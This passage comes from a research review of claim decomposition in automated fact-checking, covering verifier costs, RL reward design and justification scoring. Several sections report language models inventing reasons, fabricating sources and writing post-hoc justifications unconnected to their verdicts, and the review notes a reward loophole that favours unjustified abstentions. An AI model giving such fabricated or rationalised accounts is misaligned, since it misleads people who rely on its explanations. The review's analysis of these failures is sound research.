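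Splitting raised average balanced accuracy from 75.3 to 75.6 for GPT-4 and from 70.4 to 71.5 for AlignScore, but lowered it from 74.7 to 73.3 for MiniCheck-FT5, a classifier with 770 million parameters. MiniCheck-FT5 may not have benefited because its training examples included documents with one necessary sentence removed, which taught it to check every fact in a claim without listing them.

A weak verifier didn't always benefit from splitting either. SummaC-CV, the least accurate verifier in this comparison, scored 62.1 on whole claims and lost 3.3 points after splitting, the largest drop of any verifier. To benefit, a verifier has to judge sub-claims more accurately than whole claims, by enough to offset the errors caused by rejecting a claim when any sub-claim fails.

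Splitting the 13,000 test claims roughly doubled the cost of checking them with GPT-4, from $107 to $212. MiniCheck-FT5 checked them without splitting for $0.24. The paper advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy, but says it may still help a system find evidence. This advice covers claims that a single document can support, not claims that need facts from several.

Two years later, *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used splitting to reduce costs instead. It checks whether comments in peer reviews describe the reviewed paper correctly. GPT-5.5 rewrites each comment as up to six explicit premises without reading the paper. Jev, a cheap model, then returns the probability that each premise holds in the paper, and the lowest probability becomes the comment's score.

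The table gives AUC as a percentage (guessing gives 50) for telling comments with a factual error from those without.

| Field of the reviewed papers | Jev, whole comment | GPT-5.5, whole comment | GPT-5.5 splits, Jev checks | Cost of splitting, relative to GPT-5.5 on whole comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 49.9 | 63.2 | 63.0 | 51% |
| Machine learning | 61.2 | 66.9 | 68.7 | 47% |
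| Natural sciences | 58.7 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 47% |

Jev matched GPT-5.5's accuracy at about half the price when GPT-5.5 first split each review comment into premises for Jev to check. Review comments often imply a claim without stating it. For example, "Did the authors test other models?" suggests that they didn't. Jev was also as accurate as GPT-5.5 when people had already written out the premises, so it seems to have trouble understanding the comment rather than checking the paper. The saving depends on Jev doing the checking, because GPT-5.5 would have to read the paper several times instead of once if it also checked each premise.

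### Conflicting results on numerical claims

Splitting should suit claims about numbers, because checking them often means finding and comparing several figures. For *QUANTEMP*, V, Anand and colleagues (2024) collected 15,514 such claims from 45 fact-checking organisations and labelled them true, false or conflicting. Their system searched for evidence using either the claim itself or yes/no questions that GPT-3.5 wrote in ClaimDecomp's style. A fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier then gave a verdict.

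With the ClaimDecomp questions, macro F1 rose from 52.48 to 57.12, a gain of 4.64 points (the paper reports the relative gain, 8.84%). Splitting claims into ProgramFC's programs gave only 53.43. The questions helped most with claims that compare quantities, where macro F1 rose from 40.72 to 53.59, and least with claims about dates, where it rose from 60.29 to 61.46.

The classifier read the claim, questions and evidence together and returned one label, without judging the parts of the claim separately. V and colleagues attribute the gain to better evidence. The test somewhat favoured the questions, because the researchers had built the evidence collection partly by searching Google with the same questions. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), which introduces a successor dataset, warns that collecting evidence automatically in this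 way can bring in irrelevant passages and information from after the claim was made.

Three of the same researchers later found that questions could make verdicts less accurate. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), Chungkham, V and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B reason through each QuanTemp claim ten times, then took either the majority verdict or the verdict from the attempt that a separately trained model rated highest.

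| How the system chose a verdict | Macro F1 without sub-questions | Macro F1 with sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of ten attempts | 46.20 | 46.36 |
| Highest-rated of ten attempts | 53.23 | 51.77 |

Almost all the loss with the highest-rated attempt was on "conflicting" claims, where F1 fell from 40.27 to 35.21. In the earlier study, questions raised F1 on those claims from 35.27 to 39.72.

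Chungkham and colleagues blame "reasoning drift", in which a model abandons a correct line of reasoning because it misreads some of the information. In their example, the claim is that Kenyans abroad sent home over 400 billion shillings in 2021. One passage confirms that figure, and another gives the total as 3,718 million US dollars, about the same amount. The model treated the two figures as contradictory and answered "conflicting". They found drift in about 34% of a sample of 100 claims.

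They argue that questions about side issues make drift more likely by giving the model more details to misread. That is plausible, but their comparison reports only F1 scores, not how often the model drifted with and without the questions. They also suggest that ten attempts already cover the different aspects of a claim, which would make splitting redundant.

The two results don't necessarily contradict each other. The questions helped a small classifier get better evidence in the earlier study, while in the later one they gave more to process to a language model whose mistakes already came from its reasoning. A direct test would use the same verifier and change only whether the questions guide the search, the judgement or both.

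### More computation without splitting the claim

A pipeline makes several model calls per claim, so a fair comparison should let the direct approach use a similar amount of computation, for example by reading more evidence at once. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) describes a fact-checking competition entry that gave Qwen3-14B up to 60,000 characters of retrieved text and asked for a verdict in a single call. The entry beat the organisers' baseline and the other entries. Its developers attribute the result mainly to the amount of text, though they note that the model might have seen some of the claims in training.

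Another way is to ask the same model several times. In November 2026, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, compared this with a procedure called a Tribunal, which divides the work between several roles:

1. An advocate and a challenger each quote passages that they think support or refute the claim.
2. A program checks that the quotations exist.
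3. An auditor reads each quotation, without knowing what it is meant to show, and decides whether it supports or refutes the claim.
4. The program accepts a quotation only if the auditor agrees with the role that proposed it. It then derives a verdict from the accepted quotations, or abstains if there are none.

The Tribunal audits evidence about the whole claim without splitting it into sub-claims, so it tests whether a more elaborate procedure beats repeated direct judgements but not whether splitting does.

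The researchers used 300 AVeriTeC claims: 105 supported, 105 refuted, 45 with not enough information and 45 with conflicting evidence. They gave each procedure the same passages, a mix of the fact-checkers' own answers and answers written for other claims. The table shows the results for Qwen 3.5 9B, with differences from the single judge in percentage points.

| Procedure | Correct of 300 | Difference (95% interval) | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
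|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 186 | – | 3,754 | 46 |
| Vote of five | 196 | +3.3 (+0.3 to +6.7) | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | −7.3 (−12.7 to −2.0) | 17,244 | 111 |
| Judge, replaced when the Tribunal decides | 195 | +3.0 (0.0 to +6.0) | about 21,000 | 157 |

The Tribunal did worse than the judge because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge had classified correctly. When the Tribunal decided, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the judge's definite verdicts. Using the Tribunal's verdict when it decided and the judge's otherwise therefore worked much better than using the Tribunal alone. This combination corrected 16 of the judge's errors and introduced 7 new ones. Its gain and cost were about the same as those of voting.

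Some abstentions came from the Tribunal's rules rather than from how it read the evidence. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's economy, but three passages put the share between 8.2% and 10.9%. The judge refuted the claim, while all six versions of the Tribunal abstained. In one version, the auditor also read the figures as refuting the claim, but a rule rejected the figures because the claim named no period.

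A bigger model didn't help either. Qwen 3.5 27B, as a single judge, was right on only 156 claims because it abstained more often. In one case, it did not confirm the sentences given to two named men because the passage described the crime and punishment without naming them. This result may not hold for larger models in general, since the team developed the prompts with the 9B model, ran all the models in compressed form, and switched off their step-by-step reasoning.

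Pavlíček and colleagues then removed the fact-checkers' answers, leaving only passages written for other claims. Abstaining would normally be the best response, but the four procedures they tested still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. The 9B judge gave one on 43 of the 300 claims and the 9B Tribunal on 38. Most of these verdicts matched the official label, so the models may have relied on memory or found a passage that happened to be relevant.

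Requiring a quotation did not prevent bad reasoning. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. Both proposing roles quoted a real but unrelated passage as evidence against it. The passage mentioned a prank website called React 365 in connection with another story. The auditor agreed with them, and the Tribunal returned "refuted".

### Where splitting has helped

The clearest gains for weak verifiers came when a more capable model did the splitting. GPT-5.5 wrote the premises that Jev checked, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the sub-claims that AlignScore checked. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the stronger model's interpretation of the claim. ART's smaller models similarly improved when a larger model judged their arguments. Splitting a short claim for a strong verifier has usually brought little or no gain.

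Splitting is better suited to long texts, provided the pieces aren't too small. *MedSNIP* (2026) found that medical claims were easier to verify when related atomic facts stayed together in larger snippets. When GPT-5.4 did the splitting, the snippets scored 0.099 higher than separate facts.

Evidence matters at least as much as how finely a claim is split. The QuanTemp questions helped by improving the search for evidence. Akhter and colleagues saw a clear gain only when each sub-claim came with its own evidence and a correct label. Multi-hop claims most need evidence matched to each sub-claim, because bridge entities link their sub-claims.

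The cost of splitting depends on which models split and check the claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) points out that each sub-claim needs its own search and verifier run. A cheap verifier can offset this cost, as Jev did, but the splitter adds to it. Checking *MedSNIP*'s snippets cost 19.1% more than checking separate facts when GPT-5.4 did the splitting, and 34.1% less when GPT-OSS-20B did.

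A trace can be useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy, but only if it identifies the right part of the claim. In Akhter and colleagues' study, most of the sub-claims that Qwen3-14B labelled false were not actually false.

*MiniCheck* suggests running a classifier on each fact separately to locate an error. A system could do this after the classifier has judged the whole claim, keeping the more accurate verdict and adding a list of the parts that failed. But the list would come from a second set of judgements, so it might not show why the classifier rejected the claim.

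## How models are trained to split claims better

A prompted splitter gets no feedback on whether its sub-claims lead to the right verdict. In Hu and colleagues' tests, splitters caused wrong verdicts by dropping context or writing trivial sub-claims. One remedy is to train a model to copy human splits, as Chen and colleagues did with T5-3B, but people often split the same claim differently.

Reinforcement learning can train the splitter without example splits to copy. The splitter writes several splits of the same claim, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring splits more likely. The hard part is finding a reward function that gives high scores only to good splits.

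### Comparing splits of the same claim

Most of the systems below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek first used for mathematical reasoning. The splitter writes a group of *G* splits for one claim, and these earn rewards *r*₁, …, *r*_G. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines the advantage of split *i* as

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G),

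where std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of splits with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. If four splits of the Orwell claim earn 3, 3, 1 and 1, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the first two have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict the expected reward, and that model is typically as large as the first. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

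If every split of a claim earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the splitter learns nothing from that claim. When nearly all splits of a claim succeed, or nearly all fail, the standard deviation of their rewards is small. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that dividing by it gives these very easy and very hard claims extra weight. Some systems therefore subtract the mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation.

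### Rewards from the verifier

*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that verifiers differ in the level of detail at which their confidence is highest. The paper measures detail as log₂ of the number of facts in a sub-claim, so one fact scores 0, two score 1 and four score 2. With retrieved evidence, Llama-3-8B's confidence was highest for sub-claims with one fact, while a fine-tuned T5-3B's was highest for those with four.

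Their method, dynamic decomposition, fits the splits to the verifier. A small network with 4.73 million parameters decides whether to split each sub-claim again or leave it alone, and Llama-3-70B writes the new pieces, two at a time. The reward for a split, which PPO then uses for training, is

average confidence in the new sub-claims − confidence in the old one,

where confidence is |P(true) − P(false)| according to the verifier. This reward needs no labels for the sub-claims, but a verifier can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

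Lu and colleagues report that dynamic decomposition raised confidence by an average of 0.07 and accuracy by an average of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the accuracy gain applies only to text from the search chatbot PerplexityAI. They call the accuracy gains for ChatGPT's text negligible, but their detailed results are worse than that. On ChatGPT claims with four facts, using retrieved evidence, dynamic decomposition had the highest confidence of the five splitting methods (0.644) but the lowest accuracy (0.652, against 0.809 to 0.887 for the others).

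*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, from February 2026, makes confident mistakes costly by comparing the verifier's probabilities with the correct label. Its verifier reward is

1 − (*p̄* − *ℓ*)²,

where *p̄* is the geometric mean of the probabilities for the sub-claims, and *ℓ* is 1 if the original text is supported and 0 if it isn't. Two more rewards have equal weight. One is for correct formatting. For the other, Llama-3.3-70B works through a checklist that asks, for example, whether each sub-claim names its entities and keeps the necessary qualifiers.

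The splitter, Llama-3.1-8B, first learned to imitate about 13,700 splits by a model with 405 billion parameters, and then went through reinforcement learning. Before it splits a sentence, it has to write down relationships such as causes and comparisons, which should make it less likely to leave out a causal link.

Averaged over six test settings, macro F1 was 71.75% with the trained splitter, 69.17% with the same model and prompt but no training, 65.91% with dynamic decomposition, and 71.07% with the prompted 405-billion-parameter model. The gain over the untrained model comes entirely from the four settings that use chatbot-written biographies, the kind of text in the reinforcement learning data. In the other two settings, training lowered macro F1, from 68.57% to 67.23% on FELM and from 60.00% to 59.21% on the Bing Chat answers.

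The checklist seems to limit this kind of overfitting. When the 8B model was trained with only the format and verifier rewards, without first imitating the larger model, it wrote fewer sub-claims for FELM (3.40 per answer instead of 5.05), and macro F1 fell to 64.94%.

*Distill and Align* includes no multi-hop benchmarks. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested on HoVer and EX-FEVER in *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, but they trained the whole reasoning process, not just a splitter. Their model, Qwen3-8B, lists facts from the evidence, draws conclusions from them, and then gives a verdict. Prompting it to use this format without any training lowered its average accuracy from 58.4% to 54.0%. In a separate comparison of training methods, imitating a larger model's traces gave 73.3% and adding GRPO raised this to 75.4%, so imitation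 probably accounts for most of the improvement.

### DecomposeRL

Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, published in May, train one model to write the questions, answer them and give the verdict. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, receives a claim and its evidence and writes a trace of the form

τ = (*t*₀, *q*₁, *a*₁, *t*₁, …, *q*ₙ, *a*ₙ, *t*ₙ, *v*).

Here *t*₀ is an opening passage of reasoning that lists the sub-claims. Each question *q*ᵢ is followed by an answer *a*ᵢ from the evidence and more reasoning *t*ᵢ, and *v* is the verdict, either "supported" or "refuted". The model must ask at least two questions, and it chooses each one after writing the previous answer. It may answer "I don't know".

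One DecomposeRL example resembles the Orwell claim without the Berlin Wall part. The claim is that whoever wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* won the Nobel Prize in Literature. DecomposeRL generates questions about who wrote each book, then about whether that writer won the prize. It refutes the claim because the evidence shows that Orwell did not win.

During training, the model writes eight traces per claim, and GRPO compares their total rewards. The total is the plain sum of seven parts.

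| Reward | What earns it | What scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Following the required structure | A program |
| Verification | Giving the correct verdict | A program |
| Question count | Asking about as many questions as GPT-5-mini did for the same claim | A program |
| Diversity | Asking questions that differ in meaning | An embedding model |
| Coverage | Giving answers from which a judge can recover the correct verdict | Qwen3-32B |
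| Necessity | Asking questions whose answers the judge needs | Qwen3-32B |
| Joint quality | Asking answerable, single-fact questions and answering them correctly | Qwen3-32B |

The question-count reward is max(0, 1 − |*n*/*n*\* − 1|), where *n* is the number of questions in the trace and *n*\* is GPT-5-mini's number. The reward is 1 when the two numbers match and 0 when *n* is at least twice *n*\*. For coverage, the judge gets the claim and the answers but not the evidence. If it can't reach the correct verdict from these, the trace is missing something important.

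The joint quality reward multiplies three scores for each question and averages the products:

*R*_joint = (1/*n*) Σ *R*_ans × *R*_atom × *R*_corr.

*R*_ans is 1 if the evidence contains a full answer and 0 otherwise. *R*_atom is the share of five checks that the question passes, such as whether it asks about only one thing. *R*_corr is 1 if the answer agrees with the evidence and adds nothing to it. Multiplying the three scores prevents a model from making up for a fault in one with good results in the others. A well-formed question with an invented answer scores 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, whereas averaging would give it 0.67. "Who wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and when did construction of the Berlin Wall begin?" asks for two things and joins them with "and", so it fails two of the five checks and scores at most 0.6.

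Roy Dipta and colleagues leave out *R*_corr for "I don't know" responses, so that an honest abstention isn't penalised. But *R*_ans is still 0 when the evidence lacks the answer. A justified "I don't know" therefore scores 0, while an unjustified one, given when the evidence contains the answer, can score 1. Other rewards, such as coverage, may discourage unjustified abstentions.

### The necessity test

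Roy Dipta and colleagues find useless questions by removing one answer at a time and checking whether the judge still reaches the correct verdict. When they tried the simpler method of asking the judge how relevant each question was, it gave about 0.9 to almost every question, including tangential ones.

| Judge's verdict with all answers | Judge's verdict without this answer | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
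| Correct | Wrong | +1 | Necessary |
| Correct | Correct | +½ | Redundant |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | Neutral |
| Wrong | Correct | −1 | Harmful |

"Not enough information" counts as wrong here because every training claim is either supported or refuted. A trace's score is the lowest score among its questions, so a trace with one harmful question scores low even if its other questions are necessary.

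Suppose a trace for the Orwell claim contains three answers, and the judge correctly refutes the claim when it sees them all.

| Answer removed | Judge's likely verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| George Orwell wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | Not enough information | +1 |
| Construction of the Berlin Wall began in 1961 | Refuted | +½ |
| George Orwell never won a Nobel Prize | Not enough information | +1 |

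The trace scores ½ because the date of the Wall makes no difference once the judge has the answer that Orwell never won. Dropping the question about the date would raise the necessity reward to 1. If GPT-5-mini had generated three questions, dropping it would also lower the question-count reward from 1 to 0.67, for a net gain of about 0.17 before any change in the other rewards. If the third answer were instead that Orwell did not win *in 1961*, the judge would need the date too, and all three questions would score +1.

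Removing answers one at a time can miss answers that matter when either of two would be enough. Suppose the trace also includes the answer that Ivo Andrić was the only winner in 1961. The judge can refute the claim with either this answer or the one about Orwell's record, so removing just one doesn't change the verdict. Both therefore count as redundant, even though the judge needs at least one of them.

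The scores also depend on what the judge learned in training. The judge, Qwen3-32B, is prompted to decide from the answers, but it has very likely learned who wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. If it supplies the name itself, the first question also looks redundant.

### Results on 11 benchmarks

Roy Dipta and colleagues started with about 155,000 claims from 14 datasets and kept 5,464 for training. One filter removed claims that were too easy for MiniCheck-7B and claims where its prediction contradicted the label so strongly that the label might be wrong. They then tested on nine "in-domain" benchmarks, which share sources with the training data, and two "out-of-domain" ones. The out-of-domain benchmarks are CoverBench, which has complex claims with long evidence or tables, and LLM-AggreFact, a collection that the *MiniCheck* paper introduced.

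The table gives balanced accuracy. All the methods except MiniCheck-7B use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Decomposed Prompting is the prompted splitter with the best in-domain average.

| Method | In-domain average | Out-of-domain average | HoVer | EX-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 83.7 | 63.7 | 71.0 | 82.7 |
| Chain of thought | 83.3 | 68.5 | 70.9 | 83.8 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 80.5 | 67.5 | 73.8 | 82.9 |
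| Decomposed Prompting | 81.9 | 65.8 | 69.0 | 78.0 |
| FOLK | 80.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 80.2 |
| ProgramFC | 77.3 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 74.6 |
| QACHECK | 79.3 | 60.9 | 59.1 | 65.4 |
| DecomposeRL | 86.3 | 69.8 | 76.4 | 87.6 |

Every method that split claims by prompting had a lower in-domain average than asking the same model for only a label. DecomposeRL beat the label-only prompt by 2.6 points in-domain and 6.1 out of domain. Its gains on the two multi-hop datasets were 5.4 points on HoVer and 4.9 on EX-FEVER. Its in-domain average nearly matched that of GPT-4.1-mini prompted to split claims (86.8), but it was 4.0 points behind out of domain.

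Much of the out-of-domain gain doesn't require a trained splitter. Chain-of-thought prompting alone raised the untrained model's score from 63.7 to 68.5, and DecomposeRL scored 1.3 points higher than that. The comparison also mixes the effects of splitting and training, because the label-only model had no extra training on these claims. A fairer baseline would train the same model on the same 5,464 claims and reward only the verdict.

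It is doubtful that LLM-AggreFact is an out-of-domain test for DecomposeRL. The paper's list of training sources includes 1,069 claims from LLM-AggreFact's training split, more than from any other source, although its appendix states that neither out-of-domain benchmark contributed to training. On LLM-AggreFact, DecomposeRL scored 77.0, about the same as chain of thought (77.2) and below MiniCheck-7B (80.3). Its out-of-domain advantage over chain of thought comes from CoverBench, where it scored 62.5 and chain of thought scored 59.7.

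Roy Dipta and colleagues kept the format and verification rewards throughout because training collapses without either. They measured what each of the other rewards contributes by retraining the model without it.

| Reward removed | In-domain average | Out-of-domain average | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 69.8 | 62.5 |
| Necessity | 86.2 | 65.0 | 53.9 |
| Coverage | 86.2 | 65.9 | 57.1 |
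| Diversity | 85.7 | 66.6 | 58.2 |
| Joint quality | 85.6 | 67.8 | 61.5 |
| Question count | 86.2 | 68.1 | 60.9 |

Removing the necessity reward lowered the out-of-domain score by 4.8 points, the largest drop, and almost all of it was on CoverBench. The researchers conclude that this reward matters most for generalisation. That may be right, but each result comes from a single training run, and CoverBench scores also varied a lot with the share of training claims that had labels. The score was 62.5 with all the labels, 54.4 with 70% of them and 60.6 with only 10%. The researchers suggest that the labelled and unlabelled claims had conflicting effects on the model. Chance differences between runs could also produce this pattern, and they could account for some of the drop seen when the necessity reward was removed.

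Labels mattered less elsewhere. The in-domain average was still 84.6 when 10% of the claims had labels and the majority verdict of the eight traces replaced many of the missing labels. But the HoVer score fell from 76.4 to 70.4, slightly below the label-only prompt's score.

The judge, Qwen3-32B, accounts for most of the training compute. A full run took 240 GPU-hours. Replacing the judge with eight small classifiers trained on its earlier judgements cut this to 48 GPU-hours and lowered the in-domain average by 0.5 points. The trained model doesn't need a judge when it checks new claims.

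All these results come from tests where the evidence was supplied, so they don't show whether DecomposeRL's questions would help a search. *DeLIVeR* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) trains a splitter to write questions that help a search. The splitter writes four to eight questions, and a program uses them to retrieve facts from a database. A separate model, which stays unchanged during training, reads only the claim and those facts before giving the verdict, so the questions can affect the verdict only through the evidence they retrieve.

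### Whose verdict the rewards test

In DecomposeRL, the model that writes the trace also gives the verdict, and it can see the evidence throughout. The necessity reward tests whether removing an answer changes the judge's verdict. Roy Dipta and colleagues describe this reward as scoring each step's "causal contribution to the final verdict", but they don't remove the answer from the trained model's own trace and have that model decide again.

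Coverage and necessity therefore measure whether the answers are enough for another reader to reach the correct verdict. That is useful in a trace, because a person checking it is in much the same position as the judge, but it doesn't show that the trained model relied on those answers. The model could have reached its verdict in the opening passage and then produced answers to justify it, and those answers would still earn the same rewards.

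The rewards don't require the verdict to follow from the trace. The program compares the model's verdict with the correct label, and the coverage reward compares the judge's verdict with the same label, but neither compares the two verdicts with each other. A trace can therefore earn the full coverage reward and still end in the wrong verdict.

The answers in a DecomposeRL trace can be inconsistent with one another, and none of the seven rewards measures this. In one of the paper's failure cases, the claim was that three of the five highest-earning golfers on the 2001 PGA Tour were American, but the evidence listed four. DecomposeRL first counted three Americans, leaving out Davis Love III. It then listed all five golfers in order of earnings, including Love, and still returned "supported" with a confidence of 0.998.

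## How justifications are written, scored and used by readers

Few people will work through a trace like the one about the golfers, so many systems also give a justification in ordinary prose. They can produce it in several ways, and the method limits how much the justification can reveal about the verdict.

### Four ways to write a justification

The simplest way to get a justification is to ask the model for one after the verdict. If the prompt already contains the word "refuted", the model only needs to find a reason against the Orwell claim. It might choose the list of laureates, the date of Orwell's death or the award to Ivo Andrić, depending on which reads best. It can also invent a reason. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 explain why a claim was true and, separately, why it was false. One false claim ranked the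 baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins. The explanation for "true" attributed that rank to Wikipedia, while the explanation for "false" correctly ranked him fifth.

A model that writes its justification before the verdict can use that text in choosing it. For the Orwell claim, it would first name the author, find the year and look up the laureate. But the verdict may not follow from the justification. In the Labor Day example, the model's reasoning led to "refuted", but it entered "supported". A model may also discuss posthumous prizes in a long chain of thought without showing whether they affected the verdict. It may already have been likely to choose "refuted" before it wrote the justification, which researchers test by changing the order of verdict and justification.

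A program can instead assemble the justification by copying from the trace: "Author: George Orwell. Construction of the Wall began: 1961. Orwell won the prize in 1961: no. Verdict: refuted." This adds no new facts, but it copies any mistakes in the trace, such as a wrong year for the Wall. It also leaves out how the steps connect, so a reader can't tell whether the year affected the verdict.

The last way to write a justification is to have a model summarise the trace. The result reads better, but the model can add claims that aren't in the trace. "Orwell did not win in 1961" could become "Orwell lost to Ivo Andrić in 1961", which wrongly implies that Orwell was a candidate. The model can also drop an "I don't know" that would have warned the reader.

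Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, describe a 2025 system that writes such a summary after the verdict:

1. GPT-4o writes ten yes/no questions, five from a prompt that assumes the claim is true and five from one that assumes it is false.
2. The system searches the web, and GPT-4o-mini answers each question "yes", "no" or "unverified".
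3. A program counts the answers in each group. A small classifier turns the six counts into one of PolitiFact's labels.
4. GPT-4o-mini writes an article from the questions, the explanations of their answers and the verdict.

The classifier receives only the six counts, so it would return the same label for the Orwell claim as for any other claim with the same counts. The article would probably stress that Orwell never won the prize, but that "no" counts the same in the classifier's input as a "no" to a side question in the same group. GPT-4o-mini chooses which fact the article presents as decisive after the classifier has finished.

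Models can make errors even when copying from a structured record. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) had models explain the output of a program that recommends credit cards. The prompt included the full results and lists of permitted names and numbers. In 150 explanations from each model, a checker found 388 number errors by GPT-4o-mini, 182 by Llama-3.3-70B and none by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some were only differences in format, such as 2400.0 for 2400.00.

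Sonnet had trouble matching statements to evidence, and 985 times it broke the checker's rules about which type of evidence a statement must cite. In a summary of the Orwell trace, a similar mistake would be citing the page about the Wall for a statement about the prize. The checker reads only the names, numbers and sources that a model lists alongside its text, so these counts don't measure how often statements in the prose are false.

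A justification may also be rewritten again to suit its reader. In *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to adapt a finished explanation to a reader's background and habits. The model receives the claim, evidence, verdict, old explanation and reader profile, but no trace. It has to keep the facts while changing the emphasis, so two readers could come away with different ideas of why the Orwell claim failed. The training preferences came from language models that simulated readers.

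### Overlap with a fact-checker's text

Two papers from 2020 shaped how researchers generate and score justifications. In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, Atanasova and colleagues formed explanations by selecting existing sentences. In *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, which introduced the PubHealth dataset, Kotonya and Toni had a model write new sentences. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) point out in *Show Me the Work* that summarisation methods like these assume a fact-checker has already written an article about the claim. This limits their use for new claims.

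A fact-checker's article also provides a reference text for scoring. The usual family of scores is ROUGE, and its simplest member, ROUGE-1, counts shared words. Precision *P* is the share of the generated words that also appear in the reference, and recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the generated text. The score combines them:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose the fact-checker wrote "Orwell never won the Nobel Prize in Literature."

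| Generated justification | *P* | *R* | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orwell won the Nobel Prize in Literature. | 7/7 | 7/8 | 0.93 |
| The 1961 prize went to Ivo Andrić alone. | 2/8 | 2/8 | 0.25 |

The false sentence scores far higher than the true one because it lacks only the word "never". Longer texts rarely produce such an extreme result, but similar wording still raises the score, and using a sound argument that the fact-checker did not use still lowers it.

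### Support from the evidence

Groundedness is closer to what a reader needs. To measure it, a person or a model marks each statement in the justification that the evidence doesn't support. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) measure groundedness in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, but they call it faithfulness, which a footnote defines as factual consistency with the given evidence.

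In one study, GPT-3.5-Turbo explained claims from PolitiHop, a set of political claims that require several pieces of evidence. The study's own method is a debate in which two copies of the model list faults in a draft explanation, one with a checklist of error types and one without. The two copies read each other's lists and revise their own, repeating this until another copy judges that they agree or they reach a fixed number of rounds. A final copy then rewrites the draft.

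GPT-4 Turbo gave scores out of 5 across the whole test set, and crowdworkers checked 20 explanations per method. The table uses the version of the GPT-4 Turbo score that best matched the crowdworkers' judgments.

| Method | GPT-4 Turbo's score | Explanations without errors | Errors found by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 4.84 | 20% | 25 |
| Chain of thought | 4.91 | 5% | 42 |
| One model revises its own draft | 4.86 | 20% | 32 |
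| Debate | 4.99 | 30% | 17 |

GPT-4 Turbo gave nearly full marks to the explanations, although people found errors in most of them. Its scores barely agreed with people's scores (a rank correlation of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). The debate method produced six error-free explanations and the direct prompt produced four, but these counts are too small to establish that debate works better.

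Kim and colleagues also write that 80% of the directly prompted explanations contained invented details. That overstates the problem, because their error types include irrelevant statements that the evidence supports, such as the statement that the comedian Jeff Foxworthy is famous for his "redneck" jokes.

In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,000 explanations of Chinese news claims, 2,000 from each of eleven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Annotators compared them with evidence from fact-checking sites and found flaws in 4,891, or 22%. The most common flaw was fabrication, which appeared in 1,703 explanations. In one case, a model cited a police report and the local government to confirm a story about a butcher who had killed twelve people, although the police had found that no such case existed.

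The 22% isn't comparable with Kim and colleagues' 80%. The models in *CANDY* mostly had to rely on what they had learned in training, and the flaws include vague or overgeneralised reasoning as well as unsupported statements.

Of the 4,891 flawed explanations, 4,463 (91.2%) accompanied a wrong verdict. Guo and colleagues describe this figure as the share of wrong verdicts that came with a flawed explanation, which does not match their counts. The other 428 flawed explanations accompanied a correct verdict, and 132 of them contained fabrications. A score based only on verdicts would not detect any of these 428.

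Rewording claims as questions also reduced fabrication. For claims that had previously caused errors, it lowered GPT-4o's fabrication rate to 14%. Splitting a claim into sub-questions might therefore have the same effect, though the researchers reworded only whole claims.

### Agreement with the verdict

The remaining common check is whether the justification supports the label. This catches texts that contradict themselves. In one example from Si and colleagues, the claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called the claim false, then gave places of death and burial that confirmed it.

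A system that writes its justification after the verdict can pass this check easily, because the verdict is part of the prompt. Altoe and colleagues asked 103 journalists how well their system's summaries supported its verdicts, and 85.7% of the ratings were adequate or better. In a separate comparison, 81.2% of ratings put the summaries at least level with human ones for credibility and rigour. These ratings measure how plausible the summaries are. The journalists could not have learned from the summaries how the classifier used its six counts.

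Suppose that system refutes the Orwell claim and its article says that Ivo Andrić was the only winner in 1961. The article scores well on overlap if a fact-checker made the same point in similar words. The Nobel organisation's page supports the article, and the article agrees with the verdict, but the classifier never received Andrić's name.

Whatever the system, overlap, groundedness and agreement scores cannot be used to detect a post-hoc rationalisation, because none of them depends on how the model reached the label. Overlap scores compare the justification with the reference text, groundedness scores compare it with the evidence, and agreement scores compare it with the label.

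### What readers do with justifications

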